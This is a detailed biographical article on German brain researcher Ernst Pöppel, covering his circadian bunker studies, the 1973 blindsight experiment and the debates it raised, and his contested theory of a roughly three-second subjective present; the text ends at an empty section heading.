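# Ernst Pöppel: career, research and public views of a German brain researcher

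## Education and first research on biological clocks, 1940–1970

Ernst Pöppel, born in 1940, is a German psychologist and neuroscientist. He is best known for a 1973 study of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. The patients could still respond to visual stimuli in a region where they reported seeing nothing, an ability that other researchers later named blindsight. Pöppel also spent decades studying how the brain orders events in time. This research began before his work on vision and grew out of experiments on people living in a bunker. He founded the Institute of Medical Psychology at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich and headed it until 2008.

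### Training in Freiburg, Innsbruck and Andechs

Most dates for his early career come from Pöppel himself. He was born in Schwessin, Pomerania, now part of Poland, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* he supplied to the website of the Institute of Medical Psychology, which he founded. He finished school at the Kepler-Gymnasium in Freiburg in 1959, served in the German navy in 1960 and 1961, and from 1962 studied psychology and biology at Freiburg, Munich and Innsbruck. He received his doctorate in psychology from Innsbruck in 1968. The Parmenides Foundation's *Prof. Dr. Ernst Pöppel* lists the same three universities, but he directs a centre at the foundation, so the profile is hardly independent evidence. *Oszillatorische Komponenten in Reaktionszeiten* ("Oscillatory components in reaction times"; Pöppel, 1968) provides some evidence of the doctorate from the time, as it cites an Innsbruck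 dissertation of that year under his name.

Pöppel did much of his early research at the Max Planck Institute of Behavioral Physiology, which had sites at Seewiesen and Andechs in Bavaria. He held a NASA fellowship there in 1965–66 and a Max Planck Society fellowship from 1966 to 1968, according to his Institute of Medical Psychology CV. Some other biographical summaries date the start of this research to 1964.

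Serge Daan's biography of Jürgen Aschoff, who headed the rhythm research at Andechs, gives an outside account of these years. It appeared in 2017, according to the Society for Research on Biological Rhythms (SRBR, *Biography of Jürgen Aschoff Announcement*, 2017). In the part headed *Die fröhliche Forschung* ("Cheerful research"), Daan describes Pöppel in 1966 as a Freiburg student helping with the bunker trials, and names Ivo Kohler, a psychologist of perception at Innsbruck, as his doctoral supervisor. Daan also mentions that NASA took a strong interest in the bunker and supported it with about 40,000 marks in 1965. This is consistent with the NASA fellowship in Pöppel's CV but does not confirm it. The biography is not entirely independent of Pöppel, since it recounts a conversation in which he asked Aschoff who deserved credit for discovering the human clock.

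The biography describes only one project from Pöppel's doctoral years, an abandoned experiment with mescaline. Kohler's group was using the hallucinogen, which was then still legal, to study perception, and Kohler thought it worth testing whether it changed the daily rhythm and the sense of time. Pöppel brought the idea to Aschoff, who hesitated and then agreed on condition that he himself be the first subject. On 6 May 1966 Aschoff took the drug in his study, with Pöppel, a doctoral student from Innsbruck and a physician present and a tape recorder running. He estimated intervals of time and, while hallucinating, asked for his body temperature. The hallucinations became so frightening that he refused to put anyone else through them, and the institute dropped the plan. Daan thinks the dose was probably too high. Aschoff stayed on good terms with Pöppel and supported his career.

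### Life without clocks

A circadian rhythm is a bodily cycle of about 24 hours that continues without outside time cues. Body temperature, for example, peaks toward evening and is lowest early in the morning. In *Circadian Rhythms in Man*, a 1965 article in *Science*, Aschoff wrote that apparently every organ and function of the body has such a daily rhythm. But daylight, meals and street noise normally repeat every 24 hours too, so a daily temperature curve alone cannot show whether the body keeps time or merely reacts to its surroundings. Researchers therefore isolated volunteers from daylight, clocks and news of the outside world. If a rhythm persisted and settled at a period other than 24 hours, the Earth's rotation could hardly be driving it.

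In Daan's view, an experiment in August 1961 first proved the point. A volunteer named von Holst spent 19 days in a bunker in Munich, and his cycle of sleeping and waking lengthened to 25.9 hours, so he got up about two hours later each day. He lived through only 18 cycles and came out on a Saturday thinking it was Friday. *Living Without Temporal Cues* (2020), a case study of a more recent stay in a bunker, explains that the internal clock's period is not exactly 24 hours, so light and other cues have to reset the clock every day. Researchers call such a cue a *Zeitgeber*, German for "time giver", and call a clock that runs without one "free-running".

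By the time Pöppel joined the trials at Andechs, researchers there had little doubt that humans have a biological clock. His first experiment on circadian rhythms, published in 1968, bears on the harder question of whether the body has only one. *Selection of Publication with Some Short Commentaries*, his annotated list of papers, summarises the trial. Four young adults lived together for three weeks in complete isolation. Their cycles of rest and activity stayed in step, which Pöppel described as social synchronisation, meaning that the members of the group set one another's rhythms without sun or clocks to go by. In one of the four, however, temperature regulation and kidney function ran on a slightly shorter period than the shared cycle of rest and activity. The mismatch appeared in the records as a beat, a combined effect that swells and fades as two rhythms of slightly different length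 drift in and out of step.

In one of the four people, temperature and activity kept different periods, which physiologists call internal desynchronisation. The temperature rhythm must therefore have had some source other than the person's sleeping and waking. If temperature had no clock behind it and simply rose when people moved about and fell when they lay still, it would always have the same period as activity.

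The Andechs researchers soon had more evidence than one person in one group could provide. In *Circadiane Periodik des Menschen unter dem Einfluß von Licht-Dunkel-Wechseln unterschiedlicher Periode* ("Human circadian rhythms under light-dark cycles of various periods"), Aschoff, Pöppel and Wever (1969) reported on ten people, eight living in pairs and two alone. The ceiling lights in an underground bunker followed an artificial day that the experimenters could lengthen or shorten, with a dawn and dusk of 40 minutes each. The volunteers could ignore this schedule because they had their own desk and bedside lamps. A probe recorded their rectal temperature continuously, and a gong told them when to give a urine sample.

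On an artificial day of 26⅔ hours, three of seven people adapted fully, two adapted their activity but not their body temperature, and two adapted neither. On a day of 22⅔ hours, four of five people adapted neither. The fifth slept and woke on the short day, but their body temperature kept a period of 24.8 hours. The two rhythms drifted apart by a little over two hours per cycle, so they would take about eleven days to realign. The first pair of volunteers did not notice when their day grew from 24 hours to 26⅔, but found the return to 24 hours very unpleasant.

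Aschoff and colleagues also used these limits as an argument in an older dispute. Frank Brown, a biologist at Northwestern University, held that people in a bunker might still be responding to some unknown rhythm in the environment, which the body converted into a period other than 24 hours. Aschoff and colleagues conceded that no conceivable experiment could refute this directly, since nobody can rule out every unknown influence. They replied that only a system that oscillates by itself has a limited range of periods it will follow. A stone, which has no clock, would warm and cool with a day of any length. The volunteers' temperature rhythm followed the artificial day only across a range of little more than three hours. This made Brown's hypothesis even less likely but did not disprove it.

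The three researchers made a stronger claim about the number of clocks in their summary than in their discussion. In the summary, they wrote that the findings suggest that activity and temperature "have to be considered as separate oscillators". In the discussion, they treated an oscillator for temperature as proven but left the case of activity open, because when a volunteer's activity broke away from the artificial day, it stayed in step with the temperature. That caution seems right, because the experiments show that the two rhythms can separate, but this alone doesn't establish that each has its own clock. In *Interaction Between the Sleep-Wake Cycle and the Rhythm of Rectal Temperature*, Zulley and Wever later put the share of people whose rhythms separate under constant conditions at about 30 percent. They still described the human system in terms of two or more oscillators, but ones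 that influence each other.

Later research questioned the long periods found in the bunker trials. In *Stability, Precision, and Near–24-Hour Period of the Human Circadian Pacemaker*, Czeisler, Duffy and colleagues (1999) objected that people in earlier studies had been exposed to enough light to distort the estimates, which had averaged about 25 hours for body temperature. A volunteer who switches on a lamp late in the evening shifts the clock that the experiment is meant to observe. This objection concerns the length of the free-running period and does not by itself explain how one person can show two periods at once.

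The evidence for the social synchronisation reported in 1968 is weaker. Aschoff and colleagues cited a four-person trial, evidently the same one, to argue nearly the opposite, that people who live together do not necessarily share a rhythm. One member of the group had a shorter period and did not stay in step with the others. In one of Aschoff and colleagues' own pairs, both people were active on the 26⅔-hour day, but only one person's temperature followed it. *Human sleep-wake cycles in the high Arctic*, based on sleep logs from six people isolated together in the far north, reported no synchrony within the group.

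### From hours to milliseconds

Pöppel also applied the idea of an internal oscillation to much shorter spans of time. An experiment he published with H. Giedke in 1970 connected these short spans with the daily rhythm. The experimenter named a short interval, and the subject marked it out without a watch. According to Pöppel, the intervals people produced depended on the time of day and were longer in the morning and in the evening. A longer interval means a slower internal count, as when someone lets eleven seconds pass for ten. Pöppel concluded that body temperature alone did not account for the variation. Warmth might speed up the count, but temperature is low in the early morning and high toward evening, so it would be odd for it to lengthen the intervals at both times.

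By then he had changed institutes. His CV from the Institute of Medical Psychology lists him for 1969 and 1970 as a Volkswagen Foundation postdoctoral fellow in the neurophysiology department of the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry in Munich.

Pöppel's reaction-time papers from 1968 and 1970 use a simple task in which a light or a sound appears and the subject has to make the matching response as fast as possible. He found that the response times clustered around several values, rather than the single one that would be expected, and in the 1968 paper he interpreted these clusters as the sign of an oscillation in the brain near 40 hertz (40 cycles per second).

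At 40 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. Suppose the brain can start a response at only one point in the cycle, and the stimulus restarts the cycle. If the earliest possible response comes 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, the next chances come at 225, 250 and 275. A subject who is not quite ready at 225 has to wait until 250, so very few responses fall at 237. A plot of response times over several hundred trials shows peaks 25 milliseconds apart.

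If the cycle ran on regardless of the stimulus, the chances to respond might come at 200 and 225 milliseconds on one trial and at 210 and 235 on the next. Over many trials, the gaps would fill in and leave a single peak. Pöppel's *Excitability cycles in central intermittency* (1970) used this reasoning to reject a free-running scan in favour of an oscillation that each stimulus starts. The experiment produced two distributions of reaction times for each of 24 subjects, one for lights and one for sounds, and 46 of the 48 had more than one peak. The most common gap between peaks was 30 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 33 cycles per second, so "40 hertz" is a loose label for the result.

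Vorberg and Schwarz (1987), in *Oscillatory mechanisms in human reaction times*, simulated Pöppel's analysis and concluded that it could not distinguish a distribution with several peaks from one with a single peak. They argued that the period it yielded depended on the width of the bars in the histogram. When chance alone sets the heights of the bars, a bar taller than both its neighbours appears every three bars on average. With bars 10 milliseconds wide (a figure chosen for illustration), pure noise would therefore produce peaks about 30 milliseconds apart.

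Defenders of the work replied that the simulations ignored the order of the responses in time, that some samples had been far larger than the 260 trials the critics assumed, and that the right statistical methods had not existed around 1970. The critics answered that no sample in the two basic papers exceeded 260 trials. They seem to have the stronger argument about the method as Pöppel used it in those papers.

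*Temporal Oscillations in Human Perception* (1993) gives the underlying idea some independent support. It reports an experiment on visual and auditory discrimination that also found regularly spaced peaks in individual response times. However, each step grew longer as the task became harder, which would not happen with a fixed cycle of 25 or 30 milliseconds. The result therefore supports processing in discrete steps more than it supports Pöppel's particular oscillation. He nevertheless kept the figure in his later theory of time windows.

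Pöppel had himself made a similar complaint about other people's data in a 1967 article, the first entry in his annotated list, which appeared in a German journal of parapsychology. Writing about card-guessing tests for extrasensory perception, he argued that the guesses are not statistically independent and that researchers had mistaken the resulting artefacts for proof of paranormal phenomena. Suppose ten people guess at the same sequence of 25 cards with five symbols. Chance predicts 50 hits in 250 guesses. But people share habits, such as avoiding the same symbol twice in a row, and if the sequence happens to suit the habit, all ten score well. If researchers then treat the 250 guesses as independent, the coincidence will look like telepathy.

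## The MIT years and the 1973 blindsight study

By his own account, Pöppel was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its Neurosciences Research Program, which held workshops for brain researchers, from 1971 to 1973. His publications are consistent with those dates but do not document his posts there. His annotated list includes a series of papers on the visual field from 1973 onwards. In 1977 MIT Press published the results of a workshop at the programme, which he edited with John Dowling and Richard Held, a psychologist of perception at MIT. The contributors included David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who later won a Nobel Prize for their work on the visual cortex, and Lawrence Weiskrantz, an Oxford psychologist who is now mentioned more often than Pöppel in connection with blindsight.

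### Two routes from the eye

Most fibres of the optic nerve run from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, which passes the signals on to the primary visual cortex. Each half of the visual field projects to the opposite side of the brain. Someone who loses this cortex on the left therefore goes blind to the right of the point they are looking at, whichever eye they use.

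A second route leads to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, describes as the descendant of the visual system of fishes, frogs and reptiles. This route is smaller than the main one but still substantial. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, counted ten places in the brain that receive fibres from the retina, and noted that the pathways outside the main route contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. In 1969 the neuroscientist Gerald Schneider proposed that in lower mammals the midbrain registers where something is and the cortex registers what it is. If people were built the same way, a patient without primary visual cortex should be able to locate a light but not identify it.

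Findings in patients did not seem to support this. Monkeys without the primary visual cortex could learn to tell visual stimuli apart, whereas people with similar damage reported that they were blind in the affected region, and neurologists believed them. Weiskrantz calls this a paradox, but the two groups had faced different tests. Monkeys were rewarded for reaching to the right place and did not have to report whether they saw anything. Patients sat at a perimeter, the bowl-shaped instrument that eye clinics use to map the visual field, and pressed a button when they saw a light. Patients who saw nothing never pressed it, so the test could not show whether they could respond correctly to a light they did not see. Pöppel later wrote that absolute blindness had seemed implausible to him given the findings in other primates.

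### Looking towards an unseen light

In *Residual visual function after brain wounds involving the central visual pathways in man*, published in *Nature* in 1973, Pöppel, Held and Douglas Frost gave patients a task closer to the monkeys'. They flashed a light in the blind field and told the patient to look towards it. The patients protested that they saw nothing. In *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, a 2016 review of half-field blindness, Chokron, Perez and Peyrin report that the patients could still direct a saccade to the light, though they suggested that they had only responded by chance.

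The test compares where the eyes went with where the light had been. A patient who is only guessing will make saccades of about the same average length whether the light was 10 or 30 degrees from the centre. If the saccades grow longer as the light moves outwards, some information about its position must have reached the parts of the brain that steer the eyes. The light must be brief, or the patient could search for it and bring it into the intact part of the visual field. When Pöppel used the method again in a study published in 1978, each light lasted 100 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to start moving, and a sound signalled when to look.

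Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, instead says that the patients in the 1973 study pointed to where they guessed the light had been. This probably confuses the study with later work. Pöppel, Brinkmann and colleagues (1978), in *Association and Dissociation of Visual Functions in a Case of Bilateral Occipital*, wrote that patients could locate targets if they had to direct "their eyes or hands" towards them, but they were summing up three studies from different laboratories. When they then tested for residual vision "as defined by" the 1973 paper, their only procedure was to record eye movements. Pöppel's word for the 1973 result is "orienting", which describes a saccade better than it describes pointing.

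Chokron and colleagues don't say how many patients took part in the 1973 study or how large the effect was. A later case suggests that the effect may have been modest. In *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, Overgaard and Mogensen (2014) report that when a patient known as DB did the task, his eye movements matched the position of the light only weakly. When he reached for the light with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. So Pöppel, Held and Frost may have chosen the less sensitive measure.

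Their basic finding has held up. Fayel, Chokron and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of contralesional and ipsilesional saccades in hemianopic patients*, compared four patients who were blind in half the visual field with six healthy people. Participants had to look towards a target and report whether they detected it. According to the review by Chokron and colleagues, the patients could direct saccades to targets in the blind field even though their spoken reports of them were no better than chance. These saccades started later than those of the healthy group and fell short of the target. Saccades into the patients' sighted half were also late, so blindness alone does not explain the delay. With only four patients, the study gives little evidence of how common the ability is.

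### Who discovered blindsight?

Whether Pöppel's 1973 paper was the first to describe blindsight depends on how the term is defined. In 1917, George Riddoch described soldiers with wounds to the visual cortex who noticed movement in a region where they could not see stationary things. Because the soldiers were aware of the movement, most researchers would now class this separately, as the Riddoch phenomenon, or as a second type of blindsight that includes some awareness.

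The next case was Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. A year later she still seemed completely blind. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey, then his doctoral student, sat with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. After seven years she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*, date the first report on her to 1967. Helen showed how much an animal can do without this cortex, but she could not tell anyone whether she saw. Humphrey suspected that she doubted it herself, because she stumbled about as if in the dark whenever something upset her.

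The patients in the 1973 study could locate a light they denied seeing, evidence that neither Riddoch's soldiers nor Helen could provide. This evidence covered only location, and LeDoux and colleagues think the patients' experience remained unclear.

Weiskrantz and colleagues went further with DB in 1974. After a surgeon removed a growth affecting his visual cortex, DB said he saw nothing on one side. When the researchers made him guess, he could locate lights and tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. LeDoux and colleagues credit Weiskrantz with the name "blindsight" and with a procedure in which the patient pressed "commentary keys" after each answer to show whether he had consciously seen anything. Pöppel's list also attributes the name to Weiskrantz and colleagues.

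Later accounts differ on who deserves credit. Werth, who works at Pöppel's own university in Munich, names Pöppel, Held and Frost as the first to show that such patients can locate stimuli by guessing. Humphrey's account goes directly from Helen to DB. Overgaard and Mogensen call the DB study "possibly the first experimental study on blindsight", but acknowledge other candidates. Going by the dates, Pöppel and his co-authors have the better claim to the basic demonstration in people, though Weiskrantz has a stronger claim than they do to having made it a question about consciousness, which is why philosophers took notice.

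### Patients with and without blindsight

Pöppel continued this research after his return to Munich. In 1977 he and his colleagues Josef Zihl and Detlev von Cramon reported that the blind field has no fixed border. Its size varied with the time of day, which Pöppel attributed to the circadian clock he had studied at Andechs.

The 1978 paper describes a patient who failed the test, a 69-year-old stonemason who had woken up one morning completely blind after a stroke in both occipital lobes, at the rear of the brain. Sight returned in a small area at the centre of his visual field. The area was 4 degrees wide when the researchers first measured it, about two thumbs' width at arm's length, and never more than 16 degrees in ordinary testing. At first he had no colour vision, and he could not recognise faces. On three dates between February and November 1975, Pöppel and colleagues flashed lights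 in his blind field at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, ten times at each position in random order, and recorded his eye movements. He was "completely unable" to tell the positions apart.

The failure is less surprising now than it would have seemed in 1973. Weiskrantz estimated in 1996 that only a minority of patients with such damage show blindsight. He thought this was mainly because human lesions nearly always spread into neighbouring areas to which the surviving pathways must connect. The stonemason's stroke had destroyed a good deal of tissue on both sides. He also tired quickly, and his visual field often shrank by half if testing continued after he complained of fatigue. The researchers tested only saccades, so they could have missed an ability that pointing would have revealed, as it did in DB.

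In 1985 Pöppel reported an intermediate case, a patient with a wedge-shaped blind area whose tip pointed towards the centre of gaze. The patient saw moving stimuli that crossed the wedge as complete, but not stationary ones. Pöppel wrote that this method "deblinded" blindsight. The patient's advantage with moving stimuli resembles that of Riddoch's soldiers.

Two further studies, both with the neuropsychologist Petra Stoerig, dealt with a weakness in the earlier work. A patient who always says "yes" will detect every light but will also report lights that were never there. Signal detection analysis therefore plots hits, meaning correct reports of a light, against false alarms, using answers collected at several levels of caution. Someone who is only guessing produces as many false alarms as hits at every level, and anyone who does better has some information about the light. According to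 Pöppel's summary, the first of these papers, written with M. Hübner in 1985, confirmed residual vision by this method.

For the second, in 1986, Stoerig and Pöppel tested five patients at three positions: one relatively central, one further out, and one inside the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no receptors. Four patients could detect the target, but only at the outer position. The result agreed with an idea Pöppel had held since the early 1970s, that the inner and outer parts of the visual field work differently. He and Frost had found, for instance, that people usually reach a target within about 10 degrees in one saccade, but fall short of more distant ones and need a second. Testing at the blind spot also let Stoerig and Pöppel check an objection that had become prominent by then.

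### Stray light and spared cortex

In 1983 John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith argued that ordinary causes could explain everything in the blindsight literature. The first was scattered light. A bright spot in the blind field casts a faint glow over the rest of the eye, and a patient might detect it with the healthy part of the retina. The glow could even guide a saccade, since a spot close to the sighted field would scatter more light into it than a distant one.

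The blind spot provides a control for stray light. If patients were detecting the glow, they should also detect it when the light falls on the blind spot, because the glow would spread from there too. Weiskrantz reports that patients could not detect a light confined to the blind spot but reliably detected the same light in the blind field around it. Werth describes another patient, HU, who had to guess whether a light had appeared. HU was right on 99 percent of 290 trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, but insisted that he had never seen a light. The experimenters measured the scattered light to exclude its influence. This evidence rules out stray light as a general explanation, though it came after 1973 and from other patients.

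Campion and colleagues also suspected that some of the primary visual cortex had survived. Robert Fendrich, Michael Gazzaniga and a colleague found a good example, a patient who showed blindsight only in a patch about one degree across, with no response in the area around it. They proposed that blindsight always needs some intact primary visual cortex.

Weiskrantz accepted that islands of this kind might explain some cases but not all. His main counterexample was GY, who had lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident at age eight. GY could follow a moving spot with his hand throughout the blind field, which would require many islands spread across it, and a brain scan during a motion task found no activity in what remained of that cortex. Experiments on monkeys give stronger evidence, because surgeons can remove the whole area and confirm that they have done so.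 Pöppel, Held and Frost could not make such a check in 1973, before hospitals had magnetic resonance scanners.

Chokron and colleagues cite evidence for the midbrain route, the obvious alternative if the primary visual cortex is not responsible. In one patient, an unseen grey stimulus influenced responses to visible ones, but the effect vanished with purple stimuli, which the superior colliculus in the midbrain cannot detect. An experiment on monkeys without primary visual cortex points instead to the lateral geniculate nucleus. When researchers temporarily switched it off, the animals lost their remaining ability to detect lights, and nearly all activity in the other visual areas of the damaged side disappeared. Signals therefore seem to travel directly from this relay to areas beyond the primary visual cortex. The idea that an old midbrain route takes over, which made the 1973 result look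 natural, is at best incomplete.

### Unconscious sight or cautious answers?

The third objection has proved the hardest to answer. Campion and colleagues suggested that the patients see faintly and are reluctant to call it seeing. In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips developed this into a full theory in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He argues that the patients have conscious vision that is weak and unlike normal sight, and that they deny it because they apply a very strict criterion for reporting that they see something.

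A numerical example shows how a strict criterion alone can make an observer look nearly blind. Suppose every trial produces a sensation whose strength varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 without a light and 2 with one. An observer with a neutral criterion says "yes" to any sensation above 1, the halfway point, and so reports 84 of every 100 lights and gives 16 false alarms in 100 blank trials. If the criterion rises to 3, the observer reports only 16 lights in 100 and almost never gives a false alarm. If the light instead appears in one of two intervals and the observer has to say which, the criterion no longer matters, because the observer only has to choose the stronger sensation. The answer is then right 92 times in 100.

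The averages are invented, but the shift is realistic. Phillips cites Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, who measured GY's criterion at about 2 units above neutral when he answered yes or no, and close to neutral when he chose between intervals. In the 1973 experiment, too, the patients made a forced guess when they looked towards the light and gave a yes-or-no answer when they denied having seen it. A strict criterion would produce this combination of responses, so the combination can't show by itself that the patients' vision was unconscious.

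Weiskrantz thought he had answered this objection, because changing a patient's criterion doesn't affect the patient's sensitivity to light. But Phillips's theory predicts the same thing, so this does little to answer the objection. Azzopardi and Cowey found a more serious difficulty for the theory. For stationary stimuli, though not for moving ones, GY did better at choosing between intervals than his yes-or-no answers would predict, even after they corrected for his strict criterion. LeDoux and colleagues take such results as evidence that blindsight differs in kind from weak normal vision. Phillips replies that GY's criterion may have varied from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they were. Azzopardi and Cowey later found patterns in GY's answers consistent with this.

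Phillips's best evidence is that GY's responses depended on the question. GY almost never responded to lights in his blind field when asked to press a button if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the field when asked to press it if he was aware of something. Overgaard and Mogensen report a similar effect in a patient called GR. When she could answer only yes or no, she denied seeing figures that she named correctly more often than chance. On a four-point scale from "not seen" through a weak glimpse to a clear image, she reported vague impressions and her accuracy rose with their clarity, so her blindsight had apparently disappeared.

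The patient HU is harder to classify. In a second experiment he rated his ability to detect each light, while the experimenters switched between a spot where he had shown blindsight and one where he had shown none. His ratings matched the location on 61 percent of 300 trials. That is too high to be chance, so he had some inkling of his ability, but it is far below the 99 percent he achieved when guessing whether a light was there. A strict criterion could explain some of the gap, but it is unclear whether it could explain all of it, because the two tasks required different judgements.

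Phillips makes a strong case that a patient's denial does not prove that nothing was experienced, though much of it rests on evidence from GY. In November 2025, Humphrey still defended the older interpretation that a person with blindsight has no visual sensation at all, and he used the condition as a model for how animals without sentience might perceive the world. He pointed to DB, who was astonished by his own success and did not feel that the guesses came from him. But a patient with faint, unfamiliar sensations and a strict criterion for reporting them might well have said the same.

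## The Munich institute, research on time, and Jülich, 1976–2008

After returning from MIT in 1973, Pöppel led a research group at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry in Munich and completed two habilitations, the postdoctoral qualification traditionally required for a professorship in Germany and Austria. He completed the first in sensory physiology at LMU's medical faculty in 1974 and the second in psychology at Innsbruck, where he had taken his doctorate, in 1976. According to his CV from the Institute of Medical Psychology, the technical university in Aachen offered him a chair in 1975. He instead became professor of medical psychology at LMU in 1976, founded the institute in 1977 and headed it until 2008.

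Medical psychology applies psychology to illness and treatment, such as how patients cope with pain or how doctors talk to them, and German medical students have to study it. Much of the work at Pöppel's Institute of Medical Psychology was closer to brain research. The institute's publication list, *Pöppel Lab*, includes studies of colour vision, of alcohol and the two halves of the brain, of rehabilitation after brain injury and of how people respond to paintings. According to ULP's short online profile, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ernst Poeppel, ML, MAE*, he had more than 200 doctoral students, and researchers came to the institute from more than 40 countries. He kept returning to the subject of time throughout these years.

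### A theory of two windows

Light and sound from the same event usually reach the brain's processing at different times. Pöppel (2004) explains in *Lost in time* that the ear converts sound into nerve signals in less than a millisecond, whereas the eye needs more than 20 milliseconds to convert light, and longer still for dim surfaces. But sound takes about 29 milliseconds to travel 10 metres, which roughly offsets the eye's delay. When someone speaks 10 metres away, the voice and the sight of the moving lips therefore reach the brain's processing at about the same time. The voice arrives first if the speaker is nearer, and second if the speaker is farther away. In a 1990 paper with Kerstin Schill and Nicole von Steinbüchel, Pöppel called the distance at which the two arrive together the "horizon of simultaneity".

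His solution was that the brain ignores exact arrival times. A stimulus starts an oscillation in groups of nerve cells, and one period, lasting 30 to 40 milliseconds, forms what he called a system state. The brain treats all signals that arrive within one system state as simultaneous. *A hypothesis concerning timing in the brain* (Pöppel, Ruhnau and colleagues, 1990) gave a more cautious estimate of 20 to 50 milliseconds.

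He had inferred this oscillation from reaction times around 1970, and he now had other observations consistent with it. In 1986 he and Nikos Logothetis reported that people's eyes tend to start following a moving target at moments about 30 milliseconds apart. He also pointed to the physicist Ernst Mach, who had noticed in the nineteenth century that a stimulus of 40 milliseconds or less seems to have no duration.

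System states are too short to combine sight and sound from every distance, though Pöppel's summary of the 1990 paper suggests that they might. Sound from 30 metres away takes 87 milliseconds to travel and arrives almost 60 milliseconds after the sight, too late for a window of 30 or 40. White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, a critical review of Pöppel's longer time window, notes that the brain combines sight and sound over at least 200 milliseconds. A slower process must therefore do at least part of the combining.

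Another laboratory has found discrete windows in vision, though much longer ones. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, showed people streams of lines, some of them slightly offset. Observers merged the offsets and could not report them separately, but only when the offsets fell within the same window. The windows lasted up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. *A common timing mechanism across different millisecond domains* describes an extension of Pöppel's model that adds a level of hundreds of milliseconds to his level of tens of milliseconds.

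On Pöppel's account, the brain then links successive system states into a subjective present of about two to three seconds, which a person experiences as "now". He called this linking "pre-semantic", meaning that it happens automatically, regardless of what the person perceives. A percept or thought keeps its identity within this window, and something else can replace it when the window closes. A drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces, for example, flips after about three seconds, as though the brain regularly checked for something new. Pöppel also interpreted blindsight as a failure of visual information to enter the window. He stressed that three seconds is an operating range that varies between people, not a physical constant.

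### Does "now" last three seconds?

Pöppel's main argument was that very different experiments produce the same figure. White reviewed the experiments one at a time and concluded that their figures differ.

In an experiment that Pöppel published with Jiri Mates and colleagues in 1994, people tapped a finger in time with regular tones between 0.3 and 4.8 seconds apart. At short intervals they tapped slightly before each tone, so they must have been predicting it. When the interval exceeded 1.8 seconds, the taps became irregular or followed the tone by an ordinary reaction time. Pöppel proposed that people can prepare a precisely timed movement only for a tone due within a few seconds.

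White cites a later experiment in which Repp and Doggett told people to predict every tone and never react. They could do it, and their timing became steadily less precise as the gap between tones grew, without any sudden change. People apparently switch to reacting because it is easier. Pöppel, Yoshihiro Miyake and Y. Onishi also found that a distracting mental task reduced anticipation at intervals of 1.5 seconds and above. Distraction should not affect an automatic process, so by Pöppel's own standard the window for tapping would be at most half as long as he thought.

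The 1987 study of intentional acts, with Margret Schleidt and Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, is part of a series based on recordings of everyday behaviour among Europeans, Trobriand Islanders, Yanomami and Kalahari Bushmen. The researchers timed acts such as chopping, pouring and stripping bark from a tree. In every culture the most common duration was between two and three seconds, although some acts lasted as long as nine.

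The results depend heavily on where one act ends and the next begins. White found no stated rule for how long a pause had to be to separate two acts, and the people who divided up the recordings knew the hypothesis. The 1987 study also left out repetitive behaviour such as eating, working and ritual dancing because of "probable outside influences", which it did not explain. Two studies of chewing show how much such choices can change the result. The average burst of chewing lasted 2.9 seconds in the study that counted a pause of 1.5 seconds as the end of a burst, and 13 seconds in the one that required a pause of 2 seconds.

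In 2004 Elzbieta Szelag, Pöppel and colleagues reported on high-functioning autistic children who had to reproduce intervals of one to five seconds. The children tended to produce about three seconds whatever the interval. Pöppel took this as a sign of the brain's own timing, which these children had trouble adjusting to the task.

However, three seconds is also the middle of the range from one to five, so a child who could not tell the intervals apart and chose a middling answer would give the same result. Pöppel himself had described a similar effect in *Lost in time*, writing that people in an experiment form a reference point at the geometric mean of the durations they have met. For one to five seconds in half-second steps, that is about 2.7 seconds. Testing intervals of two to ten seconds would distinguish between the two explanations, because a fixed window would still produce answers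 near three seconds, while a middling answer would rise above five.

The results of other studies of this kind, mostly with non-autistic people, are no clearer. Pöppel held that people reproduce intervals accurately up to about three seconds and underestimate longer ones. White looked at the same data and saw the error growing gradually, with no break at three seconds.

The results of a 1996 metronome experiment by Szelag, Pöppel and others fit White's own theory better than Pöppel's. People who hear identical beats mentally stress some of them to form groups. In the experiment, a group lasted about 2.9 seconds at one beat per second but only about 1 second at five beats per second, so people grouped about three beats at the slow rate and five at the fast one. A three-second window would have had room for fifteen at the fast rate. The number of beats changed less than the groups' duration,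 as one would expect if the limit concerns the amount of information.

White proposed that the brain has no general window and that each process combines information over whatever span suits its task. The results merge into an overall impression of what is going on, which has no fixed length. When researchers speed up a recorded story, for example, the spans over which the brain combines speech shrink accordingly. *The perceived present* (White, 2020) later described the present as a set of information that the brain has marked as "present", rather than as a moment in time.

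White's review does include some evidence in Pöppel's favour. In *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014) cut silent film clips into pieces and scrambled the pieces within stretches of different lengths. Viewers found the clips much harder to follow once the stretches grew beyond about two to three seconds. White called this the right kind of research but wanted it repeated with other senses and materials. He also accepted that memory for the exact wording of speech fades within about three seconds, which seems to affect how listeners divide sentences into phrases. The brain has so many processes that one or two on this timescale are not surprising, but Pöppel's theory requires a cluster of them, and White found no such cluster.

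### Verse lines and the Levinson award

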